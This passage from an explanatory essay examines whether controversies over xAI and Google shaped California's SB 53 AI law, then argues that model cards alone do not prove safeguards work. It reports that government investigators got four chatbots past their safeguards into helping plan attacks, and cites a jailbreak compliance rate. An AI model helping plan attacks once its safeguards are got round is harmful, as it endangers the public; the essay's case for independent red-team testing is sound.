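The row over xAI may have influenced the final law's finding that not all developers' reporting is consistent and sufficient. That finding does not appear in the July version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, so lawmakers added it during or after the row. It names no company and could equally describe Google, Meta or OpenAI.

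Google's case has an unexpected but better-documented link to the law. In a June 2025 report on regulating advanced AI, an expert group appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom quoted Google's disclosure that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. The committee quoted the disclosure again in July to explain why companies should disclose such thresholds, and Wiener agreed to require them to. The final law still requires large developers to describe their thresholds.

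It is uncertain whether the complaints in April 2025 led Google to publish the card sooner or in more detail. If they did, they helped supply lawmakers with evidence. But the card's content impressed the committee, which did not use its lateness as an argument.

SB 53 would probably have passed anyway. In 2024 Wiener wrote a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits. Newsom vetoed it and, that September, appointed the expert group, six months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) credited the group's recommendations when Newsom signed SB 53, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, judged that the recommendations "clearly informed" the bill's drafting.

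The bill was also unlikely to fail in the legislature. The committee passed it by 10 votes to 0 in July and by 12 to 1 in September. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill before the July hearing.

Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 between July and September, while criticism of xAI was still recent. Besides the audits and the higher fines, they dropped a duty to disclose the "time and extent" of the access that contracted outside testers had before release. This duty was similar to the British parliamentarians' third demand to Google. The final law requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators took part. If the two scandals had shaped the bill much, this provision should have been among the easier ones to defend.

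The origin of the EU's ban on nudification apps is much clearer, since members of the European Parliament cited Grok's images when they called for it. The norm theory may still be right about SB 53, because people rarely record that a practice survived because others defended it. But the available evidence points to the 2024 veto and the expert report as the main causes.

### Published reports as evidence of safeguards

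In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that all four chatbots it tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) could be made to help plan attacks.

Two of those products belong to the employers of the researchers who criticised xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had published more about their safety tests than xAI had, but the investigators still got past their safeguards. One successful attack on each product is not enough to rank the four companies or to show that they are equally careless. It also does not show that the critics were hypocrites, because they had mainly asked xAI to run tests and publish the results, which is still a reasonable request.

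The finding undermines the common assumption that a long model card published on time proves a model is hard to misuse. In its analyses of SB 53, the California committee warned that differences in detail between cards can create a "false impression" that some models are safer.

The numbers in a card can also mislead. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests in its jailbreak tests. The Accountability Office tested in the spring, before that model came out, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the company's figure is an average over attacks that it chose. Even if the figure is accurate, a determined attacker who keeps trying would have a fair chance of succeeding.

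A model card is good evidence of what a company tested and what it was willing to disclose. To judge the safeguards, readers need results from outsiders who chose their own attacks and retested after the company said it had fixed the problem. Raji and Buolamwini did this for face recognition, and Reuters did it on a small scale for Grok's images.
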